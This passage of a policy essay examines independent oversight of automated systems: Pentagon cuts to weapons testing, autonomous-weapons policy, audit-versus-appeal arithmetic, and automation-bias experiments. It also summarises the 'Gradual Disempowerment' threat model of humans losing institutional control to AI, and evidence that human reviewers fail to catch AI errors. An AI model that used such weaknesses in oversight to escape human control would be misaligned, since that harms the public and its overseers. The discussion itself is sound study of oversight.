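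That worry is reasonable, since facts that are harmless alone can reveal a lot together. But it is a better reason to leave details out of future reports than to hide old ones, which foreign intelligence services have had years to copy. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has republished the removed documents in its own online archive (POGO).

### What Congress did

Section 904 of the defence act for 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, and to provide for contracts with outside research centres. It sets no minimum number of staff, so the secretary who made the cut judges what is enough. Congress also ordered a report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but DOT&E had not delivered it as of May 2026.

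On 12 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, sent Hegseth 26 questions. They asked for the studies behind the order and the source of the US$300 million figure, and asked whether weapons manufacturers had helped choose which programmes left the list. They sent the questions more than a year after the order, which suggests the department had not shown Congress any analysis supporting it.

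GAO said that lawmakers could write fast-track projects explicitly into DOT&E's mandate, and that the department could build its own store of test data instead of depending on a contractor's.

### Directive 3000.09

The department defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, permits such weapons. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

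The directive doesn't specify what is appropriate. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has only seconds to act, so one human decision to switch it on may be enough. A drone that searches for vehicles to attack near a town would presumably need closer control. In Baum and Laux's terms, the directive doesn't require a human gate before each shot.

Most new autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development and another before they enter service. The department's top policy official and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Some systems are exempt, including certain operator-supervised defences against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

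All of these officials work for the department, so this isn't independent oversight, and they need good evidence to review a weapon properly. The directive requires realistic testing before a weapon enters service, and for programmes on the oversight list, DOT&E is supposed to make sure the tests are adequate. The department could weaken the directive without changing its text by giving the reviewers less thorough test results.

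In January 2026 the department announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. The directive was evidently still in effect in June, because President Trump ordered an update to it that month in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update was due within 90 days, by 3 September, with a review every year afterwards. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

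Trump's instruction calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It doesn't mention human judgement, although the update must also follow the general policy elsewhere in the memorandum. A weapon that chose its own targets could respect the chain of command if an officer had ordered its use. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions and points to the more basic difficulty that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means.

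The military has already changed its targeting doctrine to anticipate a larger role for AI. Bloomberg journalists read an unreleased version approved in April 2026, and their account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current systems, but it expects a future in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person would then be able to stop an action but would no longer have to approve it first. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

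The department replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both statements can be true because the doctrine concerns future systems. But the department has announced a network of AI agents to help commanders with targeting. Such agents usually run on generative models, which DOT&E's manual doesn't cover.

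### Spending on autonomy, and who would test it

The department requested a budget of US$1.5 trillion for 2027, which Congress was still debating in December 2026. The saving Hegseth expected from DOT&E is about US$1 for every US$5,000 requested. The request covers the whole department, from pay to missile defence, so the total doesn't show how much is for autonomous systems.

The Pentagon has more than 300 projects that involve AI. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth launched Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026, meant to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, and that its leaders set deadlines for the next steps in early December. Support in Congress is doubtful, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The army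 nevertheless wants autonomous combat vehicles and artillery in service by the 2028 budget year.

According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a portfolio office that coordinates investment in autonomy would likely handle developmental testing of autonomous weapons, and a joint task force would likely handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would create a robotics command with its own budget and its own authority over operational tests. Both plans would put testers inside organisations whose purpose is to get autonomous systems into use, though neither necessarily removes DOT&E's role.

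### Faster tests or the buyer's own tests

"We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025. A unit facing drones now is in danger while it waits for a weapon, and another year of testing does not help it. The services also already have professional testers. The navy's testing command describes itself in DVIDS's *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony* as the navy's "sole independent" operational tester, and its outgoing director said its aim was "to prevent discovery in combat". On this view, a second office that reviews the same plans mainly adds delay.

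The navy's testers may be excellent, but they work for the service that wants the ship. DOT&E judges the results of their trials, without repeating them, on behalf of people who aren't buying the weapon. A faster navy test can't replace that judgment. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the cuts save, though this is a forecast, as is Hegseth's figure. Warren and Norcross also wrote that the services are reducing their testing capabilities. If so, the services may be unable to take over DOT&E's work.

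Speed and independence conflict less than Hegseth implies. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the department involve testers from the start and test in short, repeated rounds, so that engineers find faults while they are still cheap to fix. The department agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly with five, and rejected one. By August, according to Warren and Norcross, it had not addressed any of them. CNAS also suggests saving time by adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, since a crash puts fewer people at risk.

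Under Hegseth's September 2026 order on defences against drones, once one service has cleared a system or a test result, other services facing the same threat must use that work to speed up their own approval, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This mostly avoids waste for a net or a jammer, but a learned model that recognises drones over a desert may do worse over a city full of birds, even though the threat is the same. The order allows a new safety review when a material change creates new risk, so much depends on whether officials count a new setting as a material change.

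### How to tell whether testing got worse

GAO found a higher risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not report a confirmed case. Weapons take years to develop and test, so the lack of a scandal by 2026 is weak evidence that the cut did no harm.

Comparing test results with later performance in the field would be more useful than counting reported faults, which would mislead because an office with fewer testers finds fewer of them. If tests found that a drone's target alerts were correct 90 per cent of the time, but troops found them correct 60 per cent of the time, the tests missed something important. A widening gap across many weapons after 2025 would suggest that testing had become worse, as would a rise in expensive repairs for faults that a realistic trial should have exposed.

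Researchers could also compare the programmes that DOT&E chose to drop from its oversight list with similar ones it kept, counting the serious faults in each group after delivery. They would have to allow for the chance that the office dropped the safest programmes first. Separately, they could check how many AI systems were tested on independent data and how often DOT&E sent back a test plan.

For AI, such comparisons require monitoring after deployment, and that monitoring looks unreliable. GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects for a report in October 2026, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty. The division that teaches the department's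 guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and GAO doubted it would fill the rest.

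## Does independent review earn its cost?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a figure for what the Pentagon would save by shrinking its testing office, but none for the faults that the testers it lost might have found. Arguments about independent review often leave out this second figure, because an auditor's salary is listed in a budget and the wrong decisions she would have prevented are not recorded anywhere.

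American constitutional law has a test that weighs both. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether the government could stop a man's disability benefit without first giving him a hearing. It weighed three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
- what the safeguard would cost the government in money and administrative effort.

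The man lost, partly because he could have a full hearing afterwards. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because the recipients might have nothing else to live on. The second factor is a question of fact that an agency can't answer without knowing its error rate.

### Reasons and a second look

Review has some value even when it finds no mistake. Abiri cites research showing that people are more willing to accept a decision, even an unfavorable one, if the authority gives reasons they can understand. He concludes that an accurate agency can still lack legitimacy, by which he means a widespread belief that it uses its power rightfully. Legitimacy matters in practice because benefit and tax offices depend on people to report their circumstances honestly.

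Acceptance is a poor measure of fairness, though, because a polite letter with plausible reasons may persuade someone to accept a wrong decision. The right to contest a decision therefore matters more than the explanation. Abiri wants an impartial second look, with published deadlines and remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". An ordinary appeal usually fixes only the outcome. In Robodebt, tribunal members cancelled one debt at a time while the department kept using income averaging.

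### A million decisions

Suppose an agency makes a million automated decisions a year and 2 per cent of them are wrong, so it harms 20,000 people. If 10 per cent of those people appeal and half of them win, the tribunal corrects 1,000 decisions. The other 19,000 stay wrong. Even if better access to appeals tripled the number of people who appealed, 17,000 errors would remain.

If an outside auditor picks 500 of the million files at random and decides each one again, she should expect to find about ten errors. The chance that she finds none is 0.98 to the power of 500, or about one in 24,000. In roughly 19 audits out of 20, she would find between four and 16 errors, giving an estimated error rate between 0.8 and 3.2 per cent. That estimate is rough, but the agency would learn from it that thousands of its decisions are wrong.

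The audit itself corrects only ten decisions, but it is far more valuable if the errors share a cause. If eight of the ten come from the same faulty rule, the agency can change the rule, rerun the old cases and correct about 16,000 decisions, including those of people who never complained. If all ten have different causes, the auditor has measured the problem but can't fix much of it.

Appeals are better than audits at finding rare faults. Suppose another mistake in the program affects only 200 people, all of them foster carers. An audit of 500 files has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. But if those carers appeal and win at the same rates as everybody else, the tribunal will see about ten successful cases with the same unusual feature. Somebody still has to notice that the ten cases are connected, which is hard if the tribunal does not record why people win or keeps its rulings private.

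The two methods also differ in cost. Suppose an audited file costs $200 and an appeal costs $1,000. The audit costs $100,000, or ten cents for each decision the agency makes. The 2,000 appeals cost $2 million, or $2,000 for each corrected error. If the audit leads the agency to a shared fault behind 16,000 errors, the audit costs about $6 per correction, plus the cost of rerunning the cases. If the errors have nothing in common, the audit costs $10,000 per correction, so appeals are cheaper.

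All of these figures are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions:

- The auditor recognises every error in the files she opens. If she misses half, she will report half the true rate.
- The files contain the facts she needs. If a claimant never had a chance to explain that her work was seasonal, a wrong decision may look right on paper.
- She chooses the files at random, and the agency doesn't choose them for her.
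- Every error harms the person concerned. People rarely appeal against mistakes in their favour, so appeals hardly ever correct overpayments, whereas an audit finds both kinds.
- Only people with wrong decisions appeal. In practice many people with correct decisions do so too, which makes each correction more expensive.

The calculation also doesn't account for speed. An appeal can restore one person's income this month, while a yearly audit may report long after she has fallen behind on her rent. If an agency has to choose between appeals and audits, its choice determines which people go without help.

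### Who counts the savings

Many agencies hire their own auditors. The argument for outside auditors is that an agency can benefit from its own errors, as Australia's disability scheme could.

Suppose automation saves the same agency $5 in staff time on each decision, or $5 million in total, and each wrong decision withholds $300 from a claimant. Appeals return $300,000 of the withheld money, and the agency keeps the other $5.7 million. Its accounts will show a saving of $10.7 million, more than half of which belongs to claimants.

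An internal auditor could find the $5.7 million, but she may report to the manager who promised the saving. An outside auditor has less reason to protect that manager but has interests of her own, since a watchdog that finds serious faults has a better case for a larger budget. The best answer to both problems is to publish the method and results so that others can check them.

### Democratic control and gradual disempowerment

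Outside review also lets people who don't work for an agency influence what it does. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give this concern its most far-reaching form. They argue that humanity could lose control of its own institutions through many small and sensible-looking decisions to replace people with AI, without any sudden takeover by machines. Applied to governments, their argument runs as follows:

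1. States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote. They also do so because they need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. People underestimate the importance of that second reason, because no modern state has ever managed without human labour. States that live on oil revenue give a hint of what might happen, since they depend less on taxpayers and can afford to listen to them less.
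3. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue, states will have less reason to look after people.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those outcomes more effectively.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence politics and culture, for example.
6. In the end, people may be unable to command resources or influence events, and the change may be irreversible.

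Even slow and inconsistent officials matter in this argument, because they apply the law with some judgement and can refuse an order they think is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues list efficiency, control and competition between countries as reasons for governments to replace them. Ministers in Australia and New Zealand have also given efficiency as their reason.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives only limited support to independent review. They warn that oversight boards could remain in place and still "struggle to exercise real control" over the AI systems that carry out policy. On their view, a government that automated everything its oversight bodies review might become hard to control even if it kept all of those bodies.

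Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this account for treating technology as a force that acts on a passive society. As he reads it, the feedback runs only one way, with each loss of influence leading to another. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and that their resistance can slow or reverse a trend. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. But he also thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval.

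Part of Jedlička's criticism is unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer "not necessarily", since those who gain from automation can use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion. But recent events fit Jedlička's view better than they fit a steady decline. Robodebt ended after court cases, Australian senators voted to restore assessors' judgement in aged care, and Californian unions won a human check on dismissals. Most of the disputed systems were simple programs in states that still depend heavily on taxpayers, so these cases can't confirm or refute a forecast about much more capable AI.

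Human officials were no guarantee either, since Robodebt had many and some of them hid the legal problem. The opposition that stopped the scheme needed information about what the department was doing and a body with the power to act on that information. If Jedlička is right that resistance can correct a harmful trend, a government that closes tribunals and stops publishing their findings removes some of the means of resisting. His criticism is therefore a reason to keep independent review, even for readers who find the larger forecast implausible.

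### The case against more review

Delay harms people too. If an official had to check each of the million decisions before it took effect, 49 people with correct decisions would wait for every person with a wrong one. If the official caught only half of the mistakes, 98 people would wait for each correction. People with correct decisions gain nothing from the check, and for someone with no savings, a benefit that arrives three weeks late may mean a missed rent payment.

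The people who would replace or check the machine are also unreliable. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, collects evidence of unwanted variation in human judgement. When underwriters at one insurance company priced the same cases, their prices typically differed by 55 per cent, while executives had expected about 10 per cent. In a study of asylum cases that a court had assigned at random, one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another admitted 88 per cent.

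This evidence also weakens the case for appeals. A program at least treats identical facts the same way. If tribunal members vary as much as asylum judges, some people win because they were assigned a generous member, so a successful appeal does not always prove that the first decision was wrong.

But Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein found this variation by comparing decisions. They recommend a "noise audit", in which several people decide the same cases separately and somebody compares the results. Their evidence is therefore a strong argument against trusting individual judgement and a good argument for systemic audits of both people and programs. An audit should also have two people decide at least some of the files, to find out how often the auditors disagree.

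The American law professor Cary Coglianese has argued, with David Lehr, that automation can satisfy existing legal standards. According to Abiri's summary, they set out conditions under which "regulating by robot" can remain compatible with reason-giving and review. The *Mathews* test supports their argument. Under it, courts weigh how likely a procedure is to produce mistakes, so a program that makes fewer mistakes than officials do should pass more easily. The test does not give claimants a right to a human decision for its own sake.

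The argument that a program makes fewer mistakes is a persuasive answer to anyone who thinks automation is unlawful in itself, but it needs evidence. An agency that wants to rely on it needs to measure the program's error rate, and a court has more reason to believe the figure if the agency did not produce it alone.

Another objection is that oversight can make matters worse by reassuring people. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it makes a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. The paper quotes the scholar Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can do the job. In his view, such policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

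Green criticized reliance on officials to oversee an algorithm case by case. He proposed institutional oversight instead, under which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting it. His position supports having someone outside the agency examine the system.

The last objection, which also arose over America's privacy board, is democratic. A reviewer whom voters can't remove could use her rulings to obstruct a policy she dislikes. The risk is greatest where the law leaves room for judgement and the tribunal can substitute its own decision. An auditor who only measures and publishes takes very little power from an elected government.

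### Experiments on people who check machines

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants had to make a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert.

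None of the three experiments showed automation bias, since people followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. In the second one, with 904 participants, people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that many people stereotype negatively, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this may be because the study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm.

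The only reassuring part of the result is that people trusted the machine no more than they trusted an expert, but they may have trusted both too much.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether people notice when an AI system discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with an AI system's recommendations. Some participants received advice from a system designed to be fair and others from a generic one that discriminated, and both groups were equally likely to follow it. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination" and may perpetuate it.

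Even a careful professional could fail this test, because bias often shows up only when someone compares many similar applicants, and a reviewer who sees one file at a time doesn't do that.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment that compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public. Participants could change their judgement after seeing advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Some were given more reason to trust the advice than others. The public changed their answers more often than the cadets, whatever kind of advice they saw. Advice from a human analyst whom participants had little reason to trust led to the fewest changes, which the researchers interpreted as a general bias towards automation. The cadets paid more attention to signs of reliability, such as error rates and testing, than to whether the adviser was a machine.

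The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test that, and cadets differ from the public in many other ways. Too little trust in a machine can also do harm, because a reviewer can override right answers with wrong ones.

Wilson and colleagues cite work by Michelle Vaccaro and co-authors, who combined more than 100 studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks. Adding a human reduced performance when the AI was the better of the two, but otherwise the combination did better than either alone. An official's check is therefore likely to help with a poor system and may do harm with a good one, so an agency needs to know how good its system is to judge whether the check is worthwhile.

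Evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a US child-protection hotline where a technical fault had caused an algorithm to show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Unlike many experimental subjects, they had other information about the family and experience of similar calls. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine accepts that oversight can work in such settings, but describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over time, even after being told how the algorithm worked.

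Working conditions probably account for some of these differences. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviewed earlier research and found that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, and that people rely less on the machine if they have to answer to others for their decisions. Spatola adds that explanations help only when checking one takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when the person has a reason to check. A benefits official with a daily target has little time or reason to check explanations.

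Telling people about automation bias is a weaker remedy than changing these conditions. The EU's AI Act relies partly on the weaker remedy, since it requires providers to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also find that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. The organisation using the system sets the daily target, and the provider can't change it.

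### Why the reviewer's distance matters

The people in these experiments saw a machine's advice and then decided, as an official inside the process does. The results are good evidence against relying on that official as the main safeguard. They are much weaker evidence about tribunals and auditors, because nobody in these studies played either role.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) is about software security, but its arithmetic applies to any two-stage check. If a program gets 2 per cent of cases wrong and a reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors, 0.2 per cent of cases will end up wrong only if the reviewer is no more likely to miss an error in the cases where the program tends to make one. People tend to assume this condition holds. When it doesn't, one has to add the covariance, a measure of how far the program and the reviewer struggle with the same cases.

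Suppose that 100,000 of the million decisions concern people with irregular earnings, and that the program gets 20,000 of those wrong and makes no other mistakes. An official reviews every file. She would catch any mistake in an ordinary case, but she and the program both follow the agency's legal guidance on irregular earnings. Averaged over all cases, the program has a 2 per cent chance of making an error and she has a 10 per cent chance of missing one. Multiplying these averages gives an estimate of 2,000 missed mistakes. In fact she misses all 20,000, however skilled and diligent she is, because she and the program share the same misunderstanding.

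A tribunal member who reads the law for herself could catch any of those mistakes that reaches her. She also hears from the claimant, who may have evidence that never entered the database, and she may have to publish her reasons. But organisational separation alone doesn't make a review independent. Ghanem points out that two organisations can miss the same errors if they use the same AI model or closely related ones. A regulator that audited a benefits agency with the same vendor's software might confirm the agency's errors. He also notes that a person who reads the system's decision before forming a view is no longer independent of it. A tribunal that starts from the agency's letter has this problem to some degree.

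An audit can keep the original result from influencing the auditor by hiding it until she has made her own decision. Ghanem's independence ratio could then show whether her review adds anything. The organisers plant known errors in her files and compare how often she misses those with how often she misses the program's own errors. If she misses 10 per cent of the planted errors but 40 per cent of the program's, the ratio is four, and she shares many of the program's blind spots. A ratio of one would mean her mistakes are unrelated to the program's. Applying the same test to an agency's internal reviewers would cost little more than the audit itself.

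Delay is also a weaker objection to outside review than to a compulsory check inside the process. Tribunals and auditors review decisions after they are made, so the 980,000 people who received correct decisions don't have to wait for the review.

### Germany, Finland and Canada

Some governments have permitted automation within limits set by law. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal law on administrative procedure has let a program issue an official decision without human involvement if a specific law or regulation allows this and the decision leaves no room for discretion or evaluative judgement. Section 24 also requires an agency that uses automation to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the program would have missed. For example, a claimant who writes that she earned all her money in the first half of the year has a right to have that considered, though not necessarily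 by a person.

This is stricter than New Zealand's law, where the limit on discretion depends on the minister's promise. But section 35a is only a default, and other German laws depart from it. The separate code for social benefits allows full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it doesn't expressly exclude discretionary decisions. The German limit is therefore weaker for social benefits, where mistakes can leave people without money for food.

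A ban on automated discretion might not have stopped a scheme like Robodebt, since the department could have claimed that calculating a debt involves no discretion. The duty to consider facts claimants report would have been more useful, but only to those who replied.

In 2019, Finland's Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the tax administration's automated decisions lacked an adequate legal basis, and parliament changed the law in 2023. Independent review thus led parliament to authorise automation properly, which is some evidence against the charge that review only obstructs. A Finnish authority may automate a decision if the case needs no individual judgement, or if an official has already made the judgements it needs. The program must apply rules that people wrote in advance, so a machine-learning model may not decide the case.

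Finland also requires that a person subject to an automated decision be able to ask the authority to reconsider the whole decision free of charge, and a human must handle the request. The only exception is when the authority gave the person everything she asked for. Before it switches a system on, the authority must make a formal decision that documents the rules, names the people responsible and explains how it will control quality, and it must publish that decision.

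Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, sorts systems by how much harm they could do. A federal department answers a questionnaire that gives its system an impact level from one to four, and publishes the result. The system may decide alone at levels one and two, but a human must make the final decision at levels three and four. From level two upwards, the department also needs a review by at least one outside or specialist expert before it starts using the system, and it must tell people how to challenge a decision.

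The Directive covers learning systems and tools that only advise an official, which the German and Finnish rules on full automation mostly leave alone. The experiments suggest that covering advisory tools is wise, since an official may follow a bad recommendation. They also cast doubt on the Directive's main safeguard for the most dangerous systems, which is to have a human make the final decision. Each department scores its own system, and ministers can rewrite the rules without a vote because the Directive is government policy, not an act of parliament.

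Each country's law has a safeguard the others lack: Germany requires that facts the program would overlook be considered, Finland makes the rules public and guarantees a free human reconsideration, and Canada brings in an expert before the system starts. But in all three countries, the agency is responsible for checking its own system's performance once it is running. None of these laws requires an outsider to draw a random sample of finished decisions and decide them again, although in the example of a million decisions, this review would cost ten cents for each of the million.
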